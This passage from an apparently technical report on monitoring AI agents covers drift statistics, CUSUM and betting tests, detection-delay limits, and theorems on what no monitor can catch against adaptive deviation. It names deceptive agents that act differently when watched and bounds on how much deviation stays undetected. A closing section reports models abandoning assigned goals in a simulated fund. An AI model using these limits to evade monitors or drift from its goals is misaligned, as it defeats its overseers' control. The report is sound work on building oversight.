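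Training also needs only an average over many prompts, while a monitor has to assess a single run. A reference that suits training may be wrong for monitoring. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's own past weights. This change and a new way of estimating the divergence together raised a small model's score on a set of olympiad mathematics problems from 50.8 to 53.9 percent. If a monitor's reference followed the agent in this way, it would shift along with any slow drift, and the divergence would stay small.

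### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can compute the divergence of a whole run exactly, because it is an average over every text the agent might have written. The simplest estimate uses only the tokens the agent did write. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability for those tokens to the reference's. This estimate is unbiased, so its average over many runs approaches the true divergence. On a single run it is noisy and can be negative, even though the true divergence is never negative.

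The alternative is to follow the agent's text but compute the full sum over the vocabulary at each position. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, prove that this estimate is also unbiased and never has higher variance than the log-ratio estimate. They tested it by measuring the divergence between GPT-2, a small language model, and a version of it trained to write positive film reviews. Both methods gave 6.76 nats. With one sampled text per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the log-ratio and 0.11 for the full sum, so the full sum needs about half as many samples for the same accuracy. These figures are averages over prompts, so a monitor's estimate from a single run would be noisier.

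The choice between two commands shows how the common estimators behave:

| Estimator | If the agent deletes | If it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio (K1) | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| Half the squared log-ratio (K2) | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
| Log-ratio plus $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ (K3) | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |
| Full sum | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

K2 is never negative, but it is a biased estimate of the KL divergence. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) finds that K2 is more accurate than the log-ratio with few samples but less accurate with many, because more samples reduce noise but not bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the same four estimators and treats only the full sum as exact.

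The evidence on K3 is mixed. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that it has a lower variance than the log-ratio and that practitioners often prefer it. In the film-review test, however, Amini and colleagues got an estimate of 6.28 from K3, with a standard deviation of 2.54. The results probably disagree because K3 works well when the two policies are close and badly when they are far apart. Suppose that the reference runs the tests before half of its commits, and the agent before only one in 10,000. Whenever the agent does run them, K3 gives an estimate of nearly 5,000 nats. K3 is therefore a poor choice for a monitor, which has to work when the policies are far apart. Some of the objections to K3 in the training literature don't matter here, because they concern the gradient, which a training program needs to adjust the weights and a monitor doesn't need.

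The full sum takes little extra arithmetic, because a model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary anyway. The operator still has to run the reference model over the whole history and have access to both sets of probabilities. If an interface returns only the $k$ most likely tokens, a sum over those alone can be too high or too low. In the two-command example, summing over only the delete command gives 1.96 nats, which is too high, and summing over only the other command gives −0.34 nats, which is too low.

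Zhang and Ba correct the truncated sum by drawing one token at random from the remainder and weighting its log-ratio so that the estimate is correct on average. They recommend considering the uncorrected sum when $k$ is large, because the correction adds noise. The correction also requires both models' probabilities for the drawn token, which an interface that hides most probabilities may not supply. A cruder solution is to treat all the hidden tokens as one outcome called "other". This can underestimate the divergence but never overestimates it.

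### Direction, rare tokens and tokenizers

KL divergence is not symmetric. Lambert notes that the direction used in the training penalty, from the new model to the reference, is large when the new model favors something the reference gives a low probability. It is much less sensitive to things the agent has stopped doing. If the reference runs the tests half the time and the agent runs them 1 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.64 nats from agent to reference and 1.61 nats from reference to agent. An operator who worries about skipped safety checks should therefore compute both. Both are easy to compute at each position from the full probabilities, but estimating them from sampled tokens would require samples from the reference as well as the agent.

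Very small reference probabilities cause a different problem. If the agent assigns a token a probability of 50 percent and the reference assigns it one in a billion, the log-ratio for that token is 20 nats. If the reference assigns it zero, the divergence is infinite. This is partly useful, because an action the reference would never take deserves attention. But a harmless rare spelling produces the same spike, and some services set the probabilities of unlikely tokens to zero before sampling. An operator can impose a minimum probability on the reference, which limits how much a single surprising token can contribute. With a minimum of one in 10,000, the 20 nats become 8.5.

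A small divergence is reassuring only if the reference is good. Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can be close to a reference that is close to a policy people trust, and still be infinitely far from the trusted policy. Suppose the operator never wants a folder deleted, but the reference model deletes one on 0.1 percent of steps. An agent that matches the reference exactly has a divergence of zero, but deletes about ten folders in 10,000 steps.

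Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. A reference policy trained to imitate people is uncertain in new situations, so it spreads its probability over many actions that those people would never take. An agent can then take one of these actions with little increase in divergence. They prove this for an idealized imitator and find signs of the same weakness in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. Divergence is therefore least informative to a monitor when the agent is doing work that is unfamiliar to the reference.

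The definition also assumes that both policies choose from the same set of tokens. Models from different developers usually divide text differently, so "delete" may be one token for the agent and two for the reference. The full sum at each position is then meaningless. The operator can still compare the probabilities that the two models give to a whole command, but this means returning to the noisy log-ratio. It may be simpler to use the agent's own model as the reference, with a different context.

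### Wording and consequences

KL divergence measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ, regardless of the actions' consequences. Suppose the agent writes a 200-token progress report in a chattier style than the reference would use, at an average divergence of 0.5 nats per token. The report adds 100 nats to the run's total divergence. Raising the probability of the delete command from 1 to 50 percent adds only 1.6 nats, about one-sixtieth as much, even though that command can destroy a folder.

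Over a long run, small changes in the agent's choices can also add up to large changes in the world. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a program to set insulin doses for simulated patients with diabetes, using a flawed objective that rewarded saving money on insulin. The program learned to give slightly less insulin than a sensible starting policy would. Its probabilities for each dose stayed close to that policy's, but the patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on differences in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement under the true objective.

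Their alternative is to compare how often each policy reaches each state, here each glucose level. Patient health scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. The starting policy scored −72.6, the best policy trained with a KL penalty on actions scored −73.4, and the best trained with a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9.

Comparing states doesn't solve the problem either, because a better policy also reaches new states. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a penalty of this kind could favor a policy trained on the true objective over both a safe starting policy and one that exploits a flawed reward. In many cases no penalty strength could, because a penalty heavy enough to suppress the exploit also suppressed the improvement.

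An operator can reduce the problem by measuring divergence over kinds of action instead of tokens. If every wording of a progress report counts as the same action, the chatty report contributes nothing, while the delete command still contributes 1.6 nats. Someone then has to decide which differences matter, as in writing a specification. The 1.6 nats still doesn't reflect the value of the folder, so the operator would have to weight actions by the harm they can do.

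### How fast a monitor can detect drift

The most common method for detecting a change in a stream of data is CUSUM, a running sum of evidence that E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, sets out the theory for language models. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of observing $x$ at one step of a healthy run and $p_1(x)$ its probability after drift has begun. The sum starts at zero and follows

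$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\Big)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold. Resetting $S_t$ to zero whenever it would become negative prevents a long period without drift from delaying the detection of later drift.

If the coding agent opens a file outside its folder on 10 percent of healthy steps and drift raises this to 30 percent, each such opening adds $\ln 3 = 1.10$ to the sum, and every other step subtracts 0.25. If the agent opens an outside file on steps one, four and five, the sum after each step is 1.10, 0.85, 0.60, 1.69 and 2.79. On a healthy run, ten steps with one opening lower the sum by about 1.2 on average, so the sum keeps returning to zero.

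After drift begins, the average increase per step is the KL divergence $D(p_1\|p_0)$, here 0.15 nats. The threshold depends on the false-alarm budget. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ keeps false alarms at least $\gamma$ steps apart on average. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the increase per step:

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D(p_1\|p_0)}$$

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do better than this when false alarms are rare, if it has to cope with the least favorable timing of the change. CUSUM reaches the limit when both distributions are known. The delays, in steps, are:

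| Divergence per step | One false alarm per 1,000 steps | One per 10,000 | One per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 nats | 138 | 184 | 276 |
| 0.5 nats | 14 | 18 | 28 |

Reducing false alarms from one per 10,000 steps to one per million lengthens the detection delay by only half, while a tenfold smaller divergence from the reference policy makes the delay ten times as long. An operator can therefore shorten the delay more by monitoring a signal that shows the drift more clearly than by accepting more false alarms.

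At a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 steps, about 5 percent of healthy 500-step runs will set off an alarm.

Counting opened files gives a weak signal. At one false alarm per 10,000 steps, a rise from 10 to 30 percent takes about 60 steps to detect, and a rise to 20 percent takes about 207. The delete command gives a much stronger signal, at 1.6 nats per choice. CUSUM would need about six such choices to detect the change, but by then the agent would have deleted about three folders. Where a single action can do serious damage, the operator needs a rule that blocks it, because even the best possible detector would raise the alarm too late.

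CUSUM gives the time of an alarm but, unlike a disturbance observer, doesn't estimate the size of the deviation. It could still be useful alongside an observer, for example to keep the correction switched off until there is good evidence of drift.

The formula assumes that the operator knows what drift will look like, which is rarely true. If the operator prepares for a rise to 30 percent but the rate rises only to 20 percent, the sum gains 0.019 nats per step instead of the 0.044 it would gain with a correct guess.

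The textbook version also assumes that observations are independent. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, explains why this fails in deployment. Each prompt may depend on earlier answers, tools feed their results back into the context, and users adapt to the answers they get. Xie recommends watching for a change in the distribution of a score given everything that came before it. This is easier when comparing full policies, because their probabilities already depend on the history. A simpler score, such as the number of files opened, may be quite different when a healthy agent is exploring the code than when it is writing the fix. A monitor trained on healthy runs, such as Dubey's, partly handles this by predicting each step from the ones before.

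### Tests by betting

An ordinary significance test is valid only if the operator fixes the number of observations in advance. A monitor repeats the test after every step, and each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for detecting drift in a language model that grades other models' answers. A common method, which repeats a standard test on the most recent data, raised false alarms on 75 percent of drift-free streams from one dataset and 67 percent from another.

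Tests by betting remain valid however often the operator checks the results and whenever the operator decides to stop. Statisticians call this validity at every stopping time. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each step, bets that the agent's behavior has changed from the reference. The odds are fair if the behavior hasn't changed, so no betting strategy makes money on average in that case. If the money grows a lot anyway, the behavior has probably changed. For an agent that hasn't changed, the chance that the money ever reaches 100 units is at most 1 in 100.

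For the coding agent, let $r$ be 0.9 when the agent opens an outside file and −0.1 when it doesn't, so that $r$ averages zero at the healthy rate of 10 percent. With a stake of $\lambda = 2$, each step multiplies the money by $1 + \lambda r$, which is 2.8 after an opening and 0.8 otherwise. The healthy average is $0.1 \times 2.8 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1$, so the game is fair. If drift raises the rate to 30 percent, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.153 per step on average, almost as fast as the CUSUM sum. A stake of 2.22 would give factors of 3 and 0.78, the probability ratios in CUSUM. Betting lets the monitor change its strategy as it learns, as long as it places each bet before seeing the result.

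The monitor doesn't know when drift will start, so one version of the test begins a new game with one unit at every step and adds up the money in all of them. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, write the total as

$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})(1 + \lambda_t r_t)$$

An alarm at $M_t \ge \gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms.

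Setting fair odds requires the healthy distribution, but an operator usually has only some healthy examples. Zhou and colleagues replace the true healthy average with the average over a calibration set. They prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as this set grows. Thirty examples were enough in their experiments but may not be for an agent. An estimate of 10 percent from 30 steps has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true healthy rate were 15 percent, the monitor in the game above would gain an expected 10 percent per step without any drift, and the guarantee would fail. Smaller stakes help, and Zhou and colleagues cap theirs. A stake of 0.5 reduces this gain to 2.5 percent, but the monitor also detects real drift more slowly.

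Their proof also assumes independent observations. This is more reasonable for their practical test, in which each observation was a clinical note drafted by an AI system and edited by a doctor. The notes spanned a known update to the system, which monitors that learned what to bet on detected faster than monitors with a fixed measure. Many of the doctors said the update had improved the notes, so the monitors had correctly detected a change that didn't need to be reversed. An operator of agents could make independence more plausible by treating each complete run as one observation, but the alarm would then come only after a run had ended, too late to correct it.

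In *Who Drifted*, the betting test used no calibration data and raised false alarms on 3 percent of drift-free streams. It detected 97 percent of each of three kinds of drift in one dataset and 83 to 100 percent in the other. A classical detector calibrated to the same false-alarm limit missed a subtle drift that the betting test caught.

### A test of the delay formula

Itkin measured how close real detectors come to the theoretical limit. The detectors had to notice when a language model starts to hallucinate, meaning it writes something its source documents don't support. The test set contained 2,700 generated texts, and human annotators had marked hallucinated passages in 943 of them. The detectors received 33 measurements for each token, including the model's token probabilities and signs that the text contradicted the source.

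Itkin estimated that, in these measurements, faithful and hallucinated text diverge by about 3.5 nats per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of $\ln 100/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors were far slower. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from token to token and so acts as a learned CUSUM, took 11 to 13 tokens. A linear classifier that scored each token separately took 31.

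Those delays include only the hallucinations the detectors caught, and the network and the linear classifier each caught under a third. If a miss counts as the longest possible delay, the average rises to 56 to 66 tokens. A hallucinated passage lasts about 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often comes after the passage has ended.

Most of the network's advantage came from scoring each token better. A nonlinear classifier that also scored tokens separately took 18 tokens to detect drift, and accumulating its evidence with CUSUM cut this to about 13. Much of the network's remaining gap from the theoretical delay also comes from token scoring. Its single score per token, computed from 33 measurements, carries only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats, which raises the expected delay from 1.3 tokens to 5.9. Itkin attributes the other factor of two to how quickly detection happens. The network's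 scores stay correlated for about 22 tokens, so an alarm after 11 or 12 comes too early for the formula to be exact. The standard correction for correlation doesn't work either, since it predicts a delay of about 126 tokens.

Drift in an agent should be easier to catch in one respect, because it lasts for many steps and gives the monitor more time. But the agent's operator has to compress a rich record into a few scores, and usually has no labeled examples of drift. If an agent monitor fell short of the limit by the same factor of about nine, it would need about 165 steps to detect drift instead of the 18 in the table.

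Itkin tried to close the gap by adding a measurement that compared each sentence with five fresh answers from the same model, and by changing the training objective. Neither reduced the delay. The measurements differ between faithful and hallucinated text mainly in how much they vary and only slightly in their averages, but a CUSUM of a single score responds mainly to a change in the average. Itkin suggests that the model's activations might provide a signal whose average shifts more.

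## Theory: what no monitor can guarantee against adaptive deviation

The detection delays in the previous section assume that drift does not depend on the monitor. But adaptive deviation changes with what the monitor measures, or with whether it is running. Theorems from control theory and statistics limit what any monitor can achieve against such deviation. These theorems describe idealized systems, so they apply to an agent only as far as their assumptions hold for it.

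### Where adaptive deviation comes from

Deviation can adapt to a monitor even if nobody intends to evade it. Suppose an operator runs the coding agent 100 times and keeps the run with the lowest deviation score. Each score is the true deviation plus an independent measurement error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest score is then about 3.5 below average, but the true deviation in that run is only about 1.8 below average. The rest of the apparent improvement is measurement error, because choosing the lowest score partly favored runs whose deviation the score underestimates. Training an agent on the score also favors deviation that the score misses. A disturbance observer has the same effect, because it keeps correcting until the measured deviation is gone, even if real deviation remains. A second score that isn't used for selection, training or correction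 would show the difference between the measured and real improvement.

An outside party can also cause adaptive deviation, even when the agent's policy is exactly the one the operator tested. Someone who controls a web page or mailbox that the agent reads can change its contents in response to what the agent does. The operator can log and restrict these inputs. A reference model that reads the same inputs may be misled in the same way, so a comparison with a clean context is more informative.

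A deceptive agent's policy depends on whether the agent is being watched, so restricting outside inputs doesn't remove the cause of the deviation. The agent's account of its own work is also weak evidence. The operator needs records that the agent doesn't write, such as the state of the file system or, with access to the model, its activations.

The theorems below don't depend on which of these is the cause. They concern only the relation between the deviation and the measurements.

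### Disturbances that leave no trace

If two disturbances produce exactly the same measurements, any observer must return the same estimate for both. If the quantity it is estimating differs between the two, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them. This is true for any system.

For linear systems, engineers can check in advance whether the problem will arise. In *Strong detectability and observers* (1983), Hautus defined a system as strongly detectable if its state must tend to zero whenever its measured output is zero, whatever the unknown input. The zero-output case is enough because the difference between two possible runs of a linear system is also a possible run. If two disturbances produce identical measurements, their difference is therefore a disturbance that the sensors don't register.

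Di Loreto and Ébérard (2025), in *On the existence of strong functional observer*, give a small example. A system has two unknown inputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, a measured output $y$ and a quantity of interest $z$:

$$\dot x = -x + u_1 - u_2, \qquad y = x, \qquad z = x + u_1 + u_2$$

If $x$ starts at zero and both inputs are 5, the inputs cancel in the measurement $y$ but add up in the quantity of interest $z$. So $z$ is 10 while $y$ stays at zero, and an observer who sees only $y$ cannot distinguish this from a system at rest.

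A residual that only tends to zero is weaker evidence than one that is exactly zero. In another of their examples, the measured output is $\sin(t^2)/t$, which tends to zero. The quantity of interest follows the output's rate of change, which keeps swinging between about −2 and 2 because the output oscillates faster as it shrinks. Hautus therefore defined a stricter condition, under which the quantity of interest must tend to zero whenever the output does. An ordinary observer whose estimate converges for every unknown input exists exactly when this condition holds.

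Sometimes an operator needs to know only part of a system's state. *Strong Functional Observability and Strong Functional Detectability* (Darouach, 2026) gives a test for whether an observer can recover one chosen function of the state despite unknown inputs. In one example, an unknown input moves all three state variables while both sensors read zero. But the three variables are always equal when this happens, so an observer can still recover the difference between the second and third, which neither sensor measures directly. For an agent, this suggests choosing the few quantities that matter and checking whether the records determine them, instead of trying to reconstruct everything the agent is doing.

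Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, extended the theory to deliberate attacks on systems such as power grids and water networks. An attack is undetectable if some normal operating condition would have produced the same output. They found that a monitor that checks each moment separately misses every attack that acts only on the system's internal state, while one that also uses the relations between measurements over time is much harder to mislead. Identifying an attack is harder than detecting it. A monitor can always tell which two components are under attack only if it can detect every attack on up to four, because two possible attacks fit the same data when the difference between them is itself an undetectable attack. An operator who needs to know the cause of drift to correct it should expect the same difficulty.

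Pasqualetti and colleagues also proved that injecting test signals doesn't help against the worst attacks on a linear system. The system's response to the test signal adds to its response to the attack, so subtracting the first leaves only what passive observation would have shown. This result probably doesn't carry over to agents, because a language model's response to a test question isn't simply added to its other behavior. A test, such as asking a copy of the session an unrelated question, may therefore reveal something that passive observation doesn't, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

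The limit also holds in noisy systems. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) shows that an attack on a noisy system is strictly undetectable exactly when the KL divergence between the observations with and without the attack is zero. This divergence is the denominator in the delay formula, so the delay is infinite when the divergence is zero.

For agents, the limit depends heavily on what the operator records. Reading the edits may let a monitor distinguish a correct edit from a wrong one in the same file, which it can't do by only counting them. If the scaffold logs every action in full, two agents with the same log have so far done the same things through the scaffold. They can still differ in what they would do next, and no record of past behavior can show whether they do.

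### Cancelling a disturbance takes a model of its source

A disturbance that shows up in the measurements can still be impossible to remove completely. *The internal model principle of control theory* (Wonham and Francis, 1976) shows that if a linear system's controller removes every disturbance of some class exactly, and continues to do so when the plant's parameters change slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) gives the standard examples, an integrator for sudden steps and an oscillator for sine waves. *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018) explains that without such a model, feedback can make the error small only by using a high gain.

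The observer in the earlier worked example illustrates this. It keeps a running total, which stays constant when nothing is added to it, so it contains a model of constant disturbances and no others. That is why it lags behind a ramp and amplifies a disturbance that alternates. An engineer who expects a disturbance to alternate between +1 and −1 can build this into the observer by reversing the sign of the estimate at every step:

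$$\hat d(t+1) = -\big(\hat d(t) + L\,[\,r(t) - \hat d(t)\,]\big)$$

With a gain of 0.3, the error now shrinks by 30 percent per step, so less than 3 percent remains after ten steps. But if the disturbance stops alternating and stays at 1, the new observer makes the error 18 percent larger than it would be with no correction, because it models the wrong source. The engineer could include both models, but would have to know beforehand which patterns to expect.

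For adaptive deviation, the operator would need a model of its source, including how that source reacts to correction. If the source is an outside party, no such model is available. If the source is the agent itself, the operator may be able to copy the context and run a second instance. The copy roughly predicts the agent's next actions but doesn't show which part of them is deviation. Its prediction also depends on the next correction, and the operator needs the prediction to choose that correction. A simpler model avoids this circularity only if it predicts the agent well, which becomes less likely as the agent becomes more capable.

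This is an argument by analogy, because the theorem doesn't cover adaptive deviation. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) spells out the theorem's assumptions. The first is that the source of disturbances is autonomous, meaning it receives no input from the controller or the plant. Wonham compares the source to an orchestra, with the controller and plant as "an attentive but passive audience". Deviation that reacts to the monitor violates the autonomy assumption, so the principle no longer shows what a controller must contain. Wonham leaves adaptation and learning as open questions.

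The principle also concerns only exact removal. Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2020), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, show that for some nonlinear systems no smooth controller with a finite number of state variables can keep the error at exactly zero under every small change to the system. They conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal when robustness matters. An operator of agents has no reason to aim for exact removal either, because what matters is how much deviation remains and how much damage it does.

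The principle also has a trivial exception. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* points out that a system whose output is always zero needs no model of any disturbance. Likewise, a scaffold can refuse all edits outside the folder, or an operator can switch the agent off, without predicting what the agent would have done.

### How much deviation can accumulate

Even if deviation shows in the measurements, evidence about a small shift builds up slowly. Suppose a monitor receives one score per step with independent, normally distributed noise, and drift raises the average score by $\delta$ standard deviations of that noise. Each step then yields $\delta^2/2$ nats of evidence on average, which is the KL divergence between the shifted and unshifted scores. If the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, at most 1 in 100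 healthy runs will ever set it off, as with the betting tests.

The expected evidence stays below the threshold for $n$ steps if

$$\frac{n\,\delta^2}{2} < \ln 100, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta < \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 100}{n}}$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives the total shift over the run:

$$n\,\delta < \sqrt{2n\ln 100} \approx 3.03\sqrt{n}$$

| Steps | Largest total shift (noise units) | Average shift per step |
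|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 96 | 0.096 |
| 10,000 | 303 | 0.030 |
| 100,000 | 960 | 0.0096 |

The square root arises because the total grows in proportion to the shift, while the evidence grows with the shift's square. Halving the shift halves what each step adds to the total but cuts the evidence from each step to a quarter. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the same ceiling when the shift varies from step to step.

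These figures describe typical runs, not worst cases. By the end of such a run, the evidence fluctuates by about 3 nats around its average, so some runs set off the alarm much earlier and others never do. Like the delay formula, the calculation applies when the size of the shift is known in advance. A monitor that has to allow for many sizes needs somewhat more evidence.

The same pattern holds for CUSUM, whose delay formula assumes that the size of the drift is fixed. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that the formula no longer holds if the drift shrinks as the false-alarm budget gets stricter. The delay can then grow in proportion to $\gamma$, the average time between false alarms, rather than to $\log \gamma$.

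The damage grows more slowly than the delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) defines damage as the size of the shift multiplied by the average delay. The largest possible damage before an alarm is of order $\sqrt\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the average time between false alarms. The paper's exact formulas put this maximum at about $0.77\sqrt\gamma$, or 77 noise units when $\gamma$ is 10,000 steps. This again assumes a monitor tuned to the right size of shift.

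Information theorists found a similar law for hidden messages. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved that over $n$ uses of a noisy channel, a sender can reliably transmit only about $\sqrt n$ bits without an observer noticing. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) obtained the same scaling for a broad class of channels under a limit on the KL divergence. This result requires that no mixture of the other signals looks exactly like silence, which corresponds to the observability condition. Deviation that doesn't affect the measurements is not subject to the square-root limit.

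Where the square-root limit applies, it also guarantees that the average deviation per step shrinks toward zero, even though the total keeps growing. For the coding agent, the noise in the count of outside files has a standard deviation of 0.3 per step. The ceiling is therefore about 30 extra files over 1,000 steps and about 90 over 10,000, compared with the 100 and 1,000 that a healthy agent would open. If opening an extra file does little harm, an operator can accept that.

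The guarantee does not protect against a single irreversible act. It limits the sum of many small deviations, but an agent may delete a folder in one large deviation, without showing any shift beforehand. Such actions still need a rule that blocks them in advance.

### A baseline that keeps learning

The square-root bound also assumes a fixed reference. Many monitors update theirs, because a healthy agent's behavior changes as its work does. Suppose the baseline moves 5 percent of the way toward the latest observation at each step, while the agent drifts by 0.001 per step. Without noise, the gap between them settles at

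$$\frac{0.001}{0.05} = 0.02$$

The reported drift is within 5 percent of 0.02 after about 60 steps and then stops growing. After 1,000 steps, the agent has drifted by 1, but the monitor still reports 0.02. With an alarm threshold of 0.1, a monitor with a fixed baseline would have raised the alarm after about 100 steps, but this one never does.

The disturbance observer lags behind a ramp in the same way, but its lag is only an error in the estimate. When a monitor relearns its baseline, the lag is the only part of the drift it can detect. Faster learning shrinks the lag, which makes the observer more accurate but leaves the monitor with less drift to detect.

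A baseline that learns more slowly is harder to shift. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) considers a detector that weights all its past data equally, so each new point moves the average less than the one before. The effort needed to move this baseline grows exponentially with the distance it has to move. In the example above, such an average would lag by about 0.5 after 1,000 steps, which the monitor would easily detect. But a baseline that hardly moves also fails to follow legitimate changes. If the developer widens the task at step 5,000, the monitor will keep raising alarms for thousands of steps.

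Unlike the limit on observability, this limit is avoidable because it comes from a design choice. The monitor can keep a frozen copy of the original reference beside the one that learns. After 1,000 steps, the learned baseline is 0.98 away from the frozen copy, so comparing the two reveals drift that is missing from the residual. The operator then has to decide whether the change was legitimate, and should replace the frozen copy only if it was. This requires some human attention only when the two references have moved apart.

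### Continued observation and the power to stop

Unlike continued monitoring, testing before deployment provides evidence only about behavior during the test. If behavior changes afterward, the deviation accumulates without any new evidence of it. A shift of 0.3 noise units per step adds up to 3,000 units over 10,000 unmonitored steps. The monitor described above would typically collect 4.6 nats of evidence after about 102 steps, when the total deviation was about 31 units. If the alarm stops the agent permanently, the deviation grows no further.

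Singh proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (October 2026) that a monitor with the power to stop an agent permanently can keep the agent's excess violations to roughly the square root of the length of deployment, even against an adversary that adapts to the monitor. Singh also proved that testing before deployment cannot provide such a bound.

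Stopping works where cancelling might not because it requires no model of the source and no knowledge of how the agent will respond to a correction. But it needs reliable records and a way to stop the agent that neither the agent nor an outside party can override. It also leaves the remaining work undone, including in the 1 percent of healthy runs that set off a false alarm.

A monitor has to keep its evidence from one session to the next, and also after an alarm unless the alarm stops the agent for good. If an operator divides 10,000 steps into ten sessions of 1,000 and resets the evidence to zero at the start of each, the ceiling on the total shift is ten times 96, or 960 noise units, instead of 303. The ceiling also rises if the operator restarts the agent with a fresh monitor after every alarm.

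## Experiments on drift over long contexts

An observer with a low gain handles slowly growing deviations well but sudden jumps badly, so an operator needs to know how drift arises in practice. Drift is often thought to build up as a run gets longer. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, describes goal drift as something that "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". An agent may instead respond to whatever is in its context and change its behavior only when the context changes in a relevant way. Since 2025, researchers have deliberately induced drift to find out what causes it.

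### A simulated investment fund

In May 2025, Arike and colleagues put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gives the agent one goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio low. In each step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives new prices and a budget and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. Every stock suits either the assigned goal or a competing one (profit, in this example), but never both. A program can therefore score each purchase without relying on the agent's account of its goals.

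The pressure to drift comes from messages in the context. News articles report that the fund is struggling while its competitors do well, and stakeholders write to complain about its strategy. Colleagues interrupt with unrelated technical questions. Once the agent starts buying the wrong stocks, it also receives articles praising the fund's new direction. No message contains an instruction to change the agent's goal. Emails worked best when they presented the change as a way to help someone, such as a pension fund, and less well when they were blunt demands.

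The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, compared with a baseline run without pressure. Negative differences count as zero and each reported score is an average over 20 random seeds, so chance variation alone can make a score slightly positive.

When the prompt only stated the goal, the drift scores were much too large to be due to chance. They ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the low-emissions goal. A stronger prompt, which called the stated goal the agent's "one and only goal", reduced drift significantly for every model and both goals.

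Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted most under the weak prompt when the goal was profit, with scores above 0.9. This looks more like a judgement call than forgetting, since the instruction left room for interpretation. A fund manager told to maximize profits who then hears from one worried stakeholder after another could reasonably conclude that the stakeholders want something else.

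A harder test required the agent to change course by itself. The system prompt told it to pursue profit until the fund met a target, such as a certain size, and then return to its real goal of low emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, and Arike and colleagues scored the ten quarters after it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. All the models were worse at selling the wrong stocks than at avoiding buying more.

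Longer profit phases led to more drift, as expected if drift accumulates. To test whether length was the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the original messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of these replies. The agents were apparently continuing the pattern in their context.

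In this second test, an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, so it automatically gets the maximum drift score. The test therefore shows that agents tend to imitate earlier replies, not that they adopt another goal. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues consider the evidence only suggestive. They advise against using the simulation to compare future models because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

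In a further test, the models continued each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini kept to its goal better after a profit phase by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own profit phases, but it did after one by GPT-4o mini.

### Inherited drift

In March 2026, Menon and colleagues followed up this last result by testing five newer models in the same simulation, with ten seeds and a more explicit prompt. They tested two of the models with and without extended reasoning. All of the newer models stayed close to zero drift over 30 quarters of pressure. GPT-4o mini still drifted under the same conditions, so the more explicit prompt can't explain the whole improvement.

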